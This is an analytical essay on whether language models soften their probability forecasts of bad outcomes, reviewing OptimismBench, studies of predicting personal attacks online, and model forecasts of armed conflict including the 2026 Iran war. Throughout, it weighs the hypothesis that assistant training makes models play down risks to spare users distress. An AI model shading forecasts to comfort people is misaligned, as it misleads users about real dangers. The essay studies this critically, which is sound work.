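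All six models answered questions about the same scenarios, so their combined estimates show which models were more hopeful than others, even though nobody knows the right answers. The six estimates lie within about 5 points of each other, while the Skews span about 21 points. Sonnet, Haiku and Gemini Pro were about equally hopeful, although OptimismBench labels Sonnet pessimistic and the other two optimistic. Sonnet's combined estimate is slightly higher than theirs, but differences of a point or less could easily be noise. The comparison would also be inaccurate if a model's yes-bias were stronger for one kind of question than the other.

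Someone worried about a bad outcome will usually ask only how likely it is. Sonnet's average answer to that question was 48.9%, the lowest of the six models. A user who chose Sonnet because it scores as pessimistic on OptimismBench would therefore, on average, get a lower chance of failure from it than from any of the models that score as optimistic.

Cho and Koshiyama instead say that Sonnet underestimates opportunities but is nearly accurate about risks, because its average for success is well below 50% and its average for failure is close to 50%. That is right only if half of these ventures would really succeed. If 60% would, the true failure rate is 40%, and Sonnet overestimated it by about 9 points. If only 40% would, Sonnet underestimated the failure rate by about 11 points, which would look like softening. The 50% benchmark stands for complete uncertainty, but a student who has attended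 most classes and reviewed the material is probably more likely than not to pass.

This kind of analysis is much stronger when the correct average is known. In Li and colleagues' test, exactly one of three labels applied to each text, so the answers about single labels had to average one third and the answers about their negations two thirds. Qwen's written answers and those of Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, both added up to about 5 points too much. The known averages showed that most of Jev's excess came from the plain statements and most of Qwen's from the negated ones, a difference the totals alone could not reveal.

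Differences in Skew are also easy to misread, because they are differences in the sum of two answers. On health habits, GPT-5.4-mini scored +19.9 and Sonnet −10.2. If the models differed equally on both questions, their answers to each would be only about 15 points apart, but Cho and Koshiyama present the gap as a 30-point disagreement about whether a person will keep up an exercise routine.

### How far the scenarios are from catastrophes

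Even with a better formula, OptimismBench's questions would be very different from forecasts of wars and epidemics. The scenarios are about things like baking, selling a bicycle or opening an online shop. Failure in most of them would only be disappointing, so a model's habit of protecting people from distressing news might not show up. The people and events are also invented, so no one can check a given answer against a real outcome to see whether it was too high.

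Cho and Koshiyama chose scenarios for which reasonable estimates would lie between 20% and 80%. That range suits a test of judgement because it leaves room to err in both directions, but the chance of a new war or a deadly pandemic in a given year is usually much lower. Skew is a poor measure for such low probabilities because it gives every percentage point of error the same weight. Paleka and colleagues compare two pairs of answers to opposite questions, one of 50% and 60% and the other of 89% and 1%. Both sums are 10 points away from 100%. But if 1% is the model's chance of a disaster and 89% its chance of avoiding one, the 89% implies a risk of 11%, eleven times the stated one. Paleka and colleagues therefore score inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.

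The instructions probably discouraged softening too. They ran to about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and warned against hedging. They also told the model that it was an outside observer and should estimate the probability "regardless of whether it would be a good or bad outcome". A frightened person asking a chatbot about the news is unlikely to include such instructions. If a model softens its forecasts mostly in response to a user's evident fear, that softening would not show up under these instructions.

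Yes-bias depends on whether the questions are asked separately or together. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for probabilities about future stock returns, one event at a time, and all were inconsistent to some degree. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about an event and its opposite in the same message, its answers became more consistent, and when they asked about all 14 related events together, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. On OptimismBench, where the questions were sent in separate messages, the same model scored +6.3.

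Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, got an even clearer result when GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers. They asked GPT-5 and people for the chances that Donald Trump and Joe Biden would each win various states in the 2020 election. The sum of GPT-5's figures for the two candidates differed from 100 by less than a hundredth of a point on average, while the sum of people's figures differed by about 25 points. GPT-5's skew would be practically zero, but a model with no skew could still favour either candidate far too strongly. Showing a model its earlier answers may therefore be a good way to remove yes-bias, but there is no reason to expect it to remove optimism.

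### What the base and chat models show about training

The most valuable part of OptimismBench is its comparison of 11 base models with their chat versions. Skew fell after assistant training in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. The other two families had one pair each, with skew rising by 53.5 points for Gemma-2-2b and falling by 2.8 for Mistral-Small-24B.

Cho and Koshiyama compare these results with coin tosses. If each shift were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all five Qwen pairs falling would be 1 in 32, and the chance of all four Llama pairs rising would be 1 in 16. Each result is weak on its own, especially since a unanimous shift in either direction would have been interesting. Counting both directions doubles the chances to 1 in 16 and 1 in 8.

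The contrast between the families is stronger evidence. Of these nine pairs, the four Llama pairs rose and the other five fell. If family made no difference, the chance that the four that rose would be exactly the Llama pairs is 1 in 126. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because models in a family share data and training methods and so are not really independent. Still, the difference between the families is unlikely to be an accident.

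Some of the shifts may reflect formatting problems more than judgement. Base models are less likely than chat models to return a single number in the required format, and researchers can't score a reply that they can't parse. If the readable replies differ from the rest, the base model's average will be misleading. The change in Gemma-2-2b is equivalent to about 27 points on every answer, and a formatting problem seems a more likely explanation for a change that large than a shift in judgement.

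Cho and Koshiyama hypothesise that the model families differ because of their training recipes. They argue that Qwen's rewards emphasise truthfulness, while Llama 3's emphasise helpfulness, which earlier research has linked to overconfidence. But the combined probability of success and failure also changes, which hopefulness alone wouldn't explain, though a preference for high numbers might. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour replies with high confidence scores, regardless of quality. If reward models treat stated probabilities the same way, training would raise the answers to both questions.

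Training may also make models favour particular numbers. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias* (2026) proposes that this happens when developers turn base models into assistants that rate other texts. In Li and colleagues' test, 5% and 95% made up 70% of Qwen's written answers. If a chat model tended to answer 65% whenever it was unsure, it would give 65% to both success and failure, for a Skew of +30.

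The pairs show that assistant training changes how much probability a model gives to the outcome a question names, and that the direction of the change depends on the developer's methods. This could matter a lot to someone asking about a disaster. If the shift is the same for both questions in a pair, Llama's training raises the stated chance of failure and Qwen's lowers it, though the badness of failure would not be the cause of either change.

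We don't yet know whether training also makes models more hopeful, because the separate averages cover six commercial models and no base models. Comparing these averages between each base model and its chat version would help settle the question. This wouldn't require knowing the outcomes, since the scenarios are the same before and after training. If training made a model more hopeful, its answers about success would rise and its answers about failure would fall.

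## Predicting personal attacks in online conversations

The endings of real online arguments are known, unlike those of OptimismBench's invented scenarios, so researchers can check whether a model predicts too few bad ones. In 2024, Sicilia and Alikhani gave five open chat models part of a discussion and asked whether it would end in a personal attack. Three of the five rarely predicted one. The researchers suspected that training models to avoid harm had made them reluctant to predict it. But a model that correctly expects most conversations to stay civil would make the same errors, and tests of later models have had mixed results.

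### What the five models predicted

The discussions came from two collections. In one, Wikipedia editors argue about changes to articles, and crowdworkers labelled the attacks. In the other, members of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView try to change each other's minds, and a conversation counts as containing an attack if moderators removed a comment for rudeness or hostility (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025, *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*).

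Sicilia and Alikhani took 200 conversations from each collection and report that exactly half of each set ended in an attack. They cut each conversation off at a random point and asked the model, "Will a personal attack occur at the end of the conversation?" The model reasoned briefly, then answered yes or no.

For the signed error, a "yes" counts as a forecast of 100% and a "no" as 0%. F1 combines the share of attacks that the model predicted with the share of its attack predictions that were right, and is 1 for a perfect model.

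| Model | Signed error, Wikipedia | Signed error, Reddit | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Accuracy, Reddit | F1, Wikipedia | F1, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3 | +21 | 67.5% | 58% | 0.692 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −12 | +10 | 64% | 66.5% | 0.621 | 0.747 |
| Mistral 7B | −48 | −34 | 51.5% | 52% | 0.185 | 0.461 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −44 | −32 | 53% | 54% | 0.266 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2 72B | −46 | −53 | 53.5% | 43.5% | 0.243 | 0.199 |

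Qwen's signed error of −53 on Reddit is impossible if half the conversations ended in attacks, because even a model that never predicted one would score −50. We can calculate the true share of conversations that ended in attacks from a model's signed error, accuracy and F1. All five models' scores give about 61% on Reddit and 54% on Wikipedia, so the sets were probably less evenly balanced than the paper states. Based on those shares, Qwen predicted an attack in about 9% of the Reddit conversations and Llama 3.1 70B in about 71%.

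F1 favours models that predict attacks often. If 61% of conversations end in an attack, answering "attack" every time gives an F1 of about 0.76, slightly better than Llama 3.1 70B's 0.747. Accuracy is more informative here. Llama 3.1 70B was right 66.5% of the time on Reddit, against 61% for always answering "attack". The best model that Tran and colleagues trained for this task did a little better, with 71% on a larger Reddit set.

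The yes/no format probably makes the errors look much larger than they would be as probabilities. Suppose a model gives every conversation a 40% chance of ending in an attack, and half of them actually do. Its probabilities are 10 points too low, but it will answer "no" every time, for a signed error of −50 points.

### Scores out of ten and the rescaling correction

Sicilia and Alikhani also asked the models for a score from 1 ("not likely at all") to 10 ("almost certainly"), and counted any score above 5 as a prediction of an attack. The average signed error across models and datasets shrank from −24 to −19. Mixtral and Qwen improved most, by 9 and 8 points. The Llama models' signed errors barely changed, and the larger Llama model's accuracy fell by 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

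Scores also allow a correction that Sicilia had proposed with other co-authors earlier that year (Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*). It divides the score by 10 to get a probability P and then adjusts the log-odds:

new log-odds = log(P / (1 − P)) / τ − β

The number τ scales the log-odds, and β shifts them all by the same amount. Sicilia and Alikhani chose the values that best fitted 50 labelled conversations, then tested the correction on the rest. For a yes/no prediction, the correction only moves the cutoff. For example, if τ is 1 and β is −1, any original probability above 27% becomes a prediction of an attack, so a score of 3 is enough to predict one.

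The table shows signed errors before and after rescaling, on the conversations not used to fit it.

| Model | Wikipedia, before | Wikipedia, after | Reddit, before | Reddit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3 | +3 | +15 | +10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −11 | −4 | +5 | +5 |
| Mistral 7B | −45 | −18 | −29 | +1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −35 | −15 | −22 | +36 |
| Qwen2 72B | −40 | +23 | −44 | −15 |

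The average signed error went from −20 points to +3, partly because positive and negative errors cancelled. The average absolute error fell from 25 points to 13. Rescaled Mixtral had the highest F1 in the paper, 0.779 on Reddit, but a model that always answered "attack" would get the same F1 and the same signed error of +36 if 64% of the conversations ended in an attack.

Sicilia and Alikhani suggest that the correction sometimes overshot because it fitted the 50 examples too closely. The coarse scale may also have contributed, because if a model gives most conversations the same score, moving the cutoff past that score changes all of those predictions.

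### Why realistic expectations would look like softening

The success of rescaling doesn't show that the models had been softening their predictions. Suppose a model starts from a 1 in 20 chance that an online conversation will end in an attack. It is then given an exchange that is five times as likely in a conversation heading for an attack as in a civil one. The odds of an attack rise from 1:19 to 5:19, a probability of 21%, so the model answers "no". In a test where half the conversations end in attacks, the same evidence gives odds of 5:1, or 83%. "No" is then the wrong forecast, even though the model weighted the evidence correctly.

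The gap between 21% and 83% is a constant shift in log-odds, which β corrects. Softening that halved the odds of every attack would also be a constant shift. Rescaling corrects both errors equally well, so it can't distinguish between them.

Attacks are much rarer in ordinary life than in these tests, where half the conversations contain one because the researchers paired each attack with a civil conversation from the same page or post. *Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison from GitHub, where programmers discuss software. In a random sample of threads posted shortly before or after known toxic ones in the same projects, 23 of 230 (10%) were toxic. The share across all of GitHub is presumably lower, because these projects had already had at least one toxic thread.

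Sicilia and Alikhani's prompts described the setting, such as editing a Wikipedia article, but didn't include the share of conversations that ended in attacks. Many of the excerpts gave the models little other evidence. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, found that even models trained for the task were right about 56% of the time when they saw only the first two comments. With so little evidence, a sensible forecast depends mostly on how common attacks are.

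People also underpredict attacks on this kind of test. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine student volunteers read Reddit conversations one comment at a time and raised an alarm if they expected an attack. About half the conversations ended in an attack. In the second of two main rounds, the volunteers caught 55.6% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 15.6% of the civil conversations. They therefore flagged about 36% of conversations, a signed error of roughly −14 points.

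That error is much smaller than those of Mistral, Mixtral and Qwen on Reddit, which ranged from −32 to −53. But the comparison is loose, because the volunteers learned after each conversation whether they had been right, which gave them some idea of how common attacks were. They could also wait for more comments before deciding.

### Whether assistant training is the cause

Sicilia and Alikhani take their results as some evidence that assistant training biases models against predicting harm, but they acknowledge that pre-training data could be the cause. They tested only the chat versions of five models. Developers have released base versions of all five, so someone could compare the two versions.

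The differences between the models are evidence against a uniform effect of assistant training. The Llama models had also been through it, and they predicted too many attacks on Reddit. The three models that predicted too few attacks there did so least in discussions of politics, law, culture and identity, and most in discussions of ethics. If training had taught them to avoid sensitive material, politics and identity might have been among the subjects where they underpredicted most. The comparison between topics is weak evidence, though, because some of the topic groups were small.

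The low predictions could also come from the general lean toward "no" that Braun found, since every prompt asked whether an attack would occur and none asked whether the conversation would stay civil.

The earlier paper by Sicilia and colleagues has better evidence of softening, at least in GPT-4. It tested models' probability forecasts in eight kinds of conversation, including negotiations and appeals for charity. GPT-4's forecasts averaged 11 points too low on bad outcomes (personal attacks, unhappy speakers and refusals to donate), but only 1 point too low across all outcomes. Llama-2-chat 70B's forecasts were about 6 points too low on bad outcomes and 1 point too low overall.

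A tendency to favor "no" is a less likely explanation for this result. Two of the four datasets with bad outcomes asked about the good result, such as whether a donation would occur, with the answers reversed for scoring. Favoring "no" would therefore lower the forecasts of attacks but raise the implied chance of a refusal to donate. These effects cancelled in Llama-2-chat 70B's next-word probabilities, which were 49 points too low across all outcomes but 4 points too high on bad ones.

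Unrealistic base rates could still explain some of GPT-4's error. The 11-point result combines prompts that stated how often the outcome usually occurred with prompts that gave a deliberately wrong figure or none. Giving GPT-4 the true rate improved its Brier score across all outcomes from 0.238 to 0.218, so it did use that information.

Sicilia and colleagues suspected that human raters had taught the models to play down conflict. But Llama-2-chat 7B, a smaller model from the same family, underestimated bad outcomes by less than 1 point.

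Assistant training might also lower predictions of attacks by making models expect people to behave too sensibly. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and chat models on more than 10,000 human decisions in games. In multi-round games such as bargaining, the base models predicted people's choices better by nearly ten to one. The chat models did better in one-shot games, where people are more likely to follow the textbook solution. They suggest that assistant training makes models expect textbook behaviour, while real players retaliate and respond to earlier rounds. People in online arguments retaliate too, so a chat model could underpredict attacks for this reason even if it doesn't soften its forecasts, though the games didn't test this directly.

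### Tests since 2024

Sicilia and Alikhani's figures are now mainly of historical interest because all five models date from 2024 or earlier. Later tests don't show models consistently predicting too little harm.

GPT-4o made the opposite error when Zhang and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia conversations. It predicted an attack in 73.6% of them, although only half ended in one, for a signed error of about +24. It correctly predicted 88.8% of the attacks. The prompt included four solved examples, two ending in attacks and two ending civilly, which may have suggested that attacks were common. GPT-4o also saw every comment except the last, which gave it more evidence than most excerpts in the 2024 test provided.

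Zhang and colleagues also wanted models to write possible continuations of the arguments, but found that safety training made chat models unlikely to produce offensive comments, so they had to train a model on real conversations instead. It therefore seems that a model can avoid writing attacks without also avoiding predicting them. Sicilia and Alikhani had feared that training caused models to confuse the two.

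Imran and colleagues found errors in the other direction on GitHub, where the models underpredicted toxicity. The models summarised the tone of a thread and then stated the probability that it would turn toxic. Of the 366 threads, 159 did. With a cutoff of 50%, Qwen2.5-32B caught 48% of the toxic threads and Llama 3.3 70B caught 69%, both with few false alarms. The signed errors were about −22 points for Qwen and −12 for Llama, so Qwen again predicted less harm than Llama.

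With the cutoff lowered to 30%, Qwen caught 86% of the toxic threads, and about 95% of its warnings were still correct. It distinguished toxic threads from non-toxic ones very well, but it gave many of the toxic ones a probability between 30% and 50%. Those probabilities are too low for a set in which 43% of threads turn toxic, but they might be reasonable on GitHub as a whole. They also depended heavily on the prompt. With an older style of summary, Qwen caught only 26% of the toxic threads at the 50% cutoff.

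Much of the newer research trains specialised classifiers instead of asking chat models for forecasts. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, consider large language models too slow and expensive for live moderation on busy sites, and use one only to label training data. No one seems to have published the signed error on this task for the leading assistants of 2026, so we don't know whether they predict too many attacks, as GPT-4o did, or too few.

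## Wars and military strikes

If chatbots soften their forecasts to avoid upsetting people, we would expect them to do so when asked about war. Researchers have compared models' forecasts of armed conflict with what happened, and found some probabilities too high and others too low. Two models from 2024 predicted far more escalation than occurred. On the eve of the Iran war in February 2026, five newer models gave high probabilities to a US attack, and during the first week they also gave high probabilities to some disasters that did not happen. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 gave very low probabilities to several events that happened, but some of them were good news.

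### Sorting countries by reputation

Nemkova asked Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o whether armed conflict would escalate in 22 countries. Conflict counted as escalating if deaths over a 30-day period exceeded 130% of their recent level. The models received only the country's name and the dates, and had to answer yes or no. The test covered 30 months in each country, or 660 cases, and conflict escalated in 132 of them (20%).

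The table groups the countries by how many English-language news articles they receive per violent event. The published scores are detailed enough to work out how often each model predicted escalation. The last column gives the results of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that Nemkova used for comparison.

| News coverage | Cases | Escalations | Llama predicted | GPT-4o predicted | Regression predicted |
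|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (7 countries) | 210 | 53 | 210 | 145 | 117 |
| Middle (11 countries) | 330 | 74 | 211 | 128 | 117 |
| Highest (4 countries) | 120 | 5 | 35 | 0 | 22 |
| All | 660 | 132 | 456 | 273 | 256 |

Llama predicted escalation in 69% of cases and GPT-4o in 41%, which is 49 and 21 percentage points more often than it occurred. Softening would have made them predict it less often than it occurred. The yes/no format probably exaggerates these errors, as it did for personal attacks, but it can't explain their direction, because a calibrated forecaster who knew only the country would have answered "no" all 660 times. Even in Haiti, which had the most escalations, conflict escalated in only 12 of the 30 months.

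The results for individual countries suggest that the models went wrong by judging whether a country is known for violence, which hardly changes from month to month, rather than whether its violence was about to get worse. Nemkova describes this as categorizing conflicts instead of forecasting them. Llama gave the same answer in all 30 months for 18 of the 22 countries, "yes" for 13 of them and "no" for five. GPT-4o did this for 14 countries. Both models predicted escalation in Myanmar every month, though it happened in only three. Myanmar is very violent, but deaths there can't keep jumping 30% above their recent level. Neither model ever predicted escalation in Lebanon, where it happened in eight months.

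The 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries included only five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel in October 2023. GPT-4o missed all five but was right in the other 115 cases, so its record there is better than the misses alone suggest. Half of the 120 cases came from Belarus and Poland, which had no escalations. Coverage is measured in articles per violent event, and these two countries rank high partly because they have so few violent events. Llama caught the escalation in Israel, but only because it predicted one there every month.

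GPT-4o also predicted no escalation in Ethiopia, Colombia or Syria, while it predicted escalation in Palestine in 20 of the 30 months and in Ukraine in 14. These results don't fit well with the idea that it softened its answers only for the countries its users hear most about.

The regression used eleven features of the previous 30 days, such as the number of deaths and whether violence was rising, and had no information about which country it was scoring. Its F1 was 0.402, against 0.374 for Llama and 0.333 for GPT-4o. Predicting escalation every time would also have scored 0.333. The regression caught all five escalations in the heavily covered countries, with 17 false alarms. In the least covered countries, though, it did no better than Llama, which predicted escalation there every time.

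This comparison favours the regression, because it had recent data and the models had none. Nemkova therefore ran a second test in which the models also saw monthly counts of violent events. F1 fell to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. The number of predicted escalations fell to about 201 and 154, much closer to the actual 132. The data reduced GPT-4o's signed error to about +3 points but did not help it identify which months were dangerous. Only 16% of the escalations it predicted were correct, slightly worse than the 20% expected from picking months at random.

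Even in the second test, the models had less information than the regression. They saw counts of events but not of deaths, and the counts stopped before the 30 days that the regression used. In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025), recent news had mixed effects on GPT-4's predictions. For Iran, it reduced the average error in predicted monthly deaths from 176 to 97. But it also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, from 47% to 34%, in predicting whether the conflict would escalate, ease, stay stable or be absent.

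GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are old models, and neither could search for news in these tests. Current assistants can read the latest reports before they answer, so they may not give one fixed answer per country as these models did.

### Forecasts on the eve of the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested how five newer models forecast the conflict. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models news articles dated before each one, and asked 42 questions about what would happen next. They sent each model each question once, in a separate message, and the model replied with an analysis followed by a probability.

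Li and colleagues counted an event as having happened if it had occurred by mid-March, when they wrote. They published a score for each answer, equal to 1 minus the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The forecast is therefore the score itself if the event happened, and 1 minus the score if it didn't. The table shows eight questions whose outcomes are clear.

| Event (date of question) | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 35B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Happened by mid-March? |
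|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US strikes Iran (27 Feb) | 85% | 80% | 75% | 90% | 75% | Yes |
| Iran retaliates militarily (28 Feb) | 88% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 85% | Yes |
| Strikes become a broader campaign (28 Feb) | 75% | 85% | 65% | 65% | 75% | Yes |
| Iran attacks Gulf states (28 Feb) | 85% | 88% | 65% | 80% | 88% | Yes |
| Iran leaves its nuclear non-proliferation commitments (2 Mar) | 85% | 85% | 80% | 66% | 95% | No |
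| Nuclear weapons are used (2 Mar) | 5% | 15% | 8% | 3% | 15% | No |
| US deploys ground forces (3 Mar) | 70% | 55% | 55% | 65% | 65% | No |
| Fighting becomes less intense (6 Mar) | 25% | 25% | 40% | 12% | 15% | No |

The day before the US attacked, all five models forecast that an attack was likely, which is hard to reconcile with softening. They also put the chance that Iran would abandon its non-proliferation commitments at 66% to 95%, and the chance of US ground forces at 55% to 70%. Neither had happened by mid-March. Across the seven bad events in the table, the forecasts averaged 68%, and four of the seven (57%) happened. The forecasts were therefore 11 points too high on average, but seven closely linked events from one war are far too few to establish a bias.

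Softening should be easiest to see in forecasts of rare disasters, such as those about nuclear weapons. Nobody knows the true probability, but many people would consider 15% alarmingly high for a war in which neither the United States nor Israel faced defeat. If the true probability was below 1%, even Claude's 3% was more than three times too high. Either hedging, which raises small probabilities, or yes-bias would explain this.

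The same set of answers shows some evidence of yes-bias. On 27 February, Li and colleagues also asked whether the United States could prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action. GPT-5.4 put this at 60%, after giving a US strike 75%. Gemini gave 65% and 75%, and Qwen 60% and 80%. Across all five models, the two probabilities added up to between 126% and 140%.

The two questions aren't exact opposites, because a government can try diplomacy first and attack later. But if we treat them as opposites and combine the answers to cancel yes-bias, the models' estimated chance of a strike drops to between 55% and 77%. Some of their apparent foresight may therefore come from a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Yes-bias could also be masking some softening, though the answers can be explained without any.

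Li and colleagues average their scores to compare models, and the overall figure is 0.72. They call this a measure of calibration, but the formula rewards exaggeration. If an event has a true probability p and the model answers q, the expected score is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This formula is linear in q, so the best answer is 100% whenever p is above 50% and 0% whenever it is below. A model that gave every 3% disaster a probability of zero, for whatever reason, would score better than one that answered 3%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average, 0.63, perhaps only because it tended to avoid extreme numbers.

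### What the betting market said

According to bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026), traders on the prediction market Polymarket thought an immediate attack was unlikely. On 23 February, they put the chance of a US strike that day at 2%, rising to 9% by 26 February and 13% by 27 February. Because these odds were for an immediate attack, comparing the 13% with the models' 75% to 90% doesn't show that the models predicted the war and the traders did not.

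The market's 13% forecast is not directly comparable with the models' forecasts, mainly because the models' question had no deadline. The market's forecast was for a strike by 27 February, and the strikes began on the 28th, so the traders were right to think that a strike by then was unlikely. Their prices are also compatible with the models' forecasts. The prices implied a 9% chance of a strike by 26 February and a 13% chance by the 27th, which means a risk of about 4.4% on the 27th if no strike had come before. If that daily risk had stayed the same, the chance of a strike would have reached 75% by late March and 90% by mid-April.

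The daily risk probably wouldn't have stayed constant, since bne IntelliNews thought traders saw the nuclear talks in Geneva on 26 February as a turning point. But the calculation shows how much a forecast depends on its deadline. A chatbot may say 80% when asked whether war is "likely" and 13% when asked about the next four days, without either answer being alarmist or comforting.

The models also had newer information, including news up to 27 February about the Geneva talks and the withdrawal of some embassy staff. A fair comparison would use the market's price on the same day for a strike by a later date, and ask the models about a strike by that date.

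### Did the questions give the answer away?

Li and colleagues used the American name for the attack, Operation Epic Fury, as the heading for their questions of 27 February. A model that saw the name could have inferred that an attack was coming, but only one of that day's three questions included it, and the models answered each question without seeing the others. The question about US strikes didn't include it, so the name can't explain the forecasts of 75% to 90%.

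The question that did include the name asked whether the operation's announcement signalled a broader conflict. The answers averaged 85%, compared with 81% for the plain question about strikes. Since the questions differ in other ways, we can't tell whether the name made a difference. The wording is still a problem because it seems to assume an announcement that had not yet been made public. President Trump gave the order on the evening of 27 February, and the US military announced the strikes the next day.

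The news articles may have leaked more about later events than the questions did. Claude was supposed to have no information from after the first strikes on 28 February when it answered the question about Iranian retaliation. Yet its answer mentioned Iranian missiles that had already hit US bases, and a new supreme leader whom Iran did not name until days later. Its 95% probability of retaliation is therefore not much of a forecast. News sites often update a story without changing its original date, which might be how the later events got in. The passages that Li and colleagues quote from the 27 February answers mention no later events, but they are short.

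Some articles also contained other people's forecasts. Qwen's reasoning about retaliation quotes a report from 18 February that put the chance of military action at 90%. That report was published early enough that it could also have been among the articles for the question about US strikes. The models may have partly repeated an estimate from the articles. This would be sensible, but it tells us little about how they would forecast a crisis that fewer experts had discussed.

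An even bigger problem is that Li and colleagues chose this crisis because it turned into a war. Many military build-ups end without one. Testing whether an 80% forecast was too high or too low would require asking the models the same question during those crises too. If they gave 80% every time and war followed in a third of the cases, their forecasts would be far too high overall, but the Iran forecasts alone wouldn't show it.

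### How long the war would last

The models' forecasts were more optimistic about how the crisis would end. Before the strikes, all five models predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution. GPT-5.4, for example, rated a limited nuclear deal mediated by Oman as the most likely path, even though it had given US strikes a 75% chance in response to a separate question.

This part of the study looks most like softening, but the wording of the question probably contributed. Li and colleagues asked for "the most probable pathway to de-escalation or resolution" and a realistic timeline, so even a model that expected a long war would have had to describe how it might end. The news also included reports of the earlier 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. That war was a reasonable precedent for expecting a short conflict, even if it turned out to be a poor guide.

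In the answers from 27 and 28 February, GPT-5.4 predicted that the fighting would ease within one to four weeks. Gemini predicted that the decisive period would last two to four weeks. Claude estimated that reaching the outline of a ceasefire would take two to eight weeks, and Qwen and Kimi predicted de-escalation within two to six weeks. By 6 March, most of these estimates had lengthened. Claude, for example, now estimated six to twelve weeks for a formal agreement.

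The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April, between five and six weeks after the first strikes. That was later than the forecasts from GPT-5.4 and Gemini but within the ranges from Claude, Qwen and Kimi. The ceasefire broke down on 8 July. The early estimates were at most somewhat too short as forecasts of the first halt in the fighting, but they look much more optimistic as forecasts of when the conflict would really be over.

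Other answers did predict bad outcomes. As the war spread, the models began to describe a regional conflict with worldwide economic effects, and by 6 March several predicted a frozen conflict instead of a settlement, though none predicted a world war. Li and colleagues see this as a shift from predicting rapid containment toward predicting a long struggle. A tendency to reassure readers might have slowed that shift.

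### Pricing only the most extreme version

Claude Opus 4.6's low forecasts have a different explanation. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, had an agent based on this model answer questions using only documents from before the outcome. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* describes three questions from October 2025 about whether an event would happen before the end of that year. The agent gave each event a low probability, and all three happened.

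| Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A US drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela | 15% | A CIA drone hit an empty dock on 24 December |
| An international nuclear inspection in Iran, outside the Bushehr site | 7% | Inspectors visited several sites that the June 2025 war had left undamaged |
| Israel and Lebanon announce direct talks | 3% | Civilian representatives of both governments met at a UN base, with a US chair |

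In each case, the agent considered a dramatic version of the event, correctly explained why it was unlikely, and then gave that low probability to the event as a whole. For Venezuela, it listed the country's air defences, opposition in Congress and a shortage of troops for an invasion. These are good reasons to doubt a large attack, but they are barely relevant to a drone strike on an empty dock. The agent did consider a secret CIA operation, but assumed it wouldn't involve an air strike.

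An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an invasion, a 6% chance of an air campaign without an invasion, and a 13% chance of a single small strike and nothing worse. The chance of any attack is then the sum, 20%, and most of it comes from the small strike, which is also the easiest outcome to overlook. A forecaster who thinks only about the invasion will answer 1%, which is too low even though the reasoning about invasions is sound.

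FutureSearch calls this "catastrophizing", a confusing name for forecasts that were too low, since the word usually means overestimating the chance of disaster. Here, the agent focused on a disastrous scenario and therefore rated the whole category of events as unlikely. Someone who asked about the risk of any US strike on Venezuela would have received a reassuringly low number.

Softening doesn't explain these cases well. Nuclear inspections and talks between two hostile neighbours are good news for most people, so a model that softened its forecasts should have given them probabilities that were too high. The agent gave them even lower probabilities than it gave the strike on Venezuela. No-change bias would explain all three forecasts, since each event was a departure from the apparent status quo. The agent's written reasoning fits the extreme-version error better, although a model's explanation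 doesn't always reveal what produced its answer.

The inspections are the most convincing of the three examples. A visit to any of about thirteen undamaged facilities would have counted, and inspectors had been quietly visiting some of them since late August. The agent focused on the political dispute over the bombed enrichment sites. By contrast, 15% may have been a sensible forecast for Venezuela. FutureSearch admits the strike was surprising, and events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

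### How common the error is

These three cases were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such errors occur. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), the study they come from, covers 1,417 questions. The Opus 4.6 agent's Brier score on them was 0.131, the best of the four leading models tested as agents. Poor calibration contributed only 0.005 to that score, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 7 percentage points between the agent's forecasts and how often the events happened.

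Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. Some had the worst Brier scores, and others were much worse than those of a stronger forecasting system that Liptay and colleagues had built. The second group helped guard against hindsight, because the stronger system had also made its forecasts without access to the outcomes. The experts found serious reasoning errors in 24 of the 130 forecasts (18%), which is less than 2% of all the questions. Estimating the probability of only the extreme version was one of several types of error, and Liptay and colleagues don't report how many of the 24 cases involved it.

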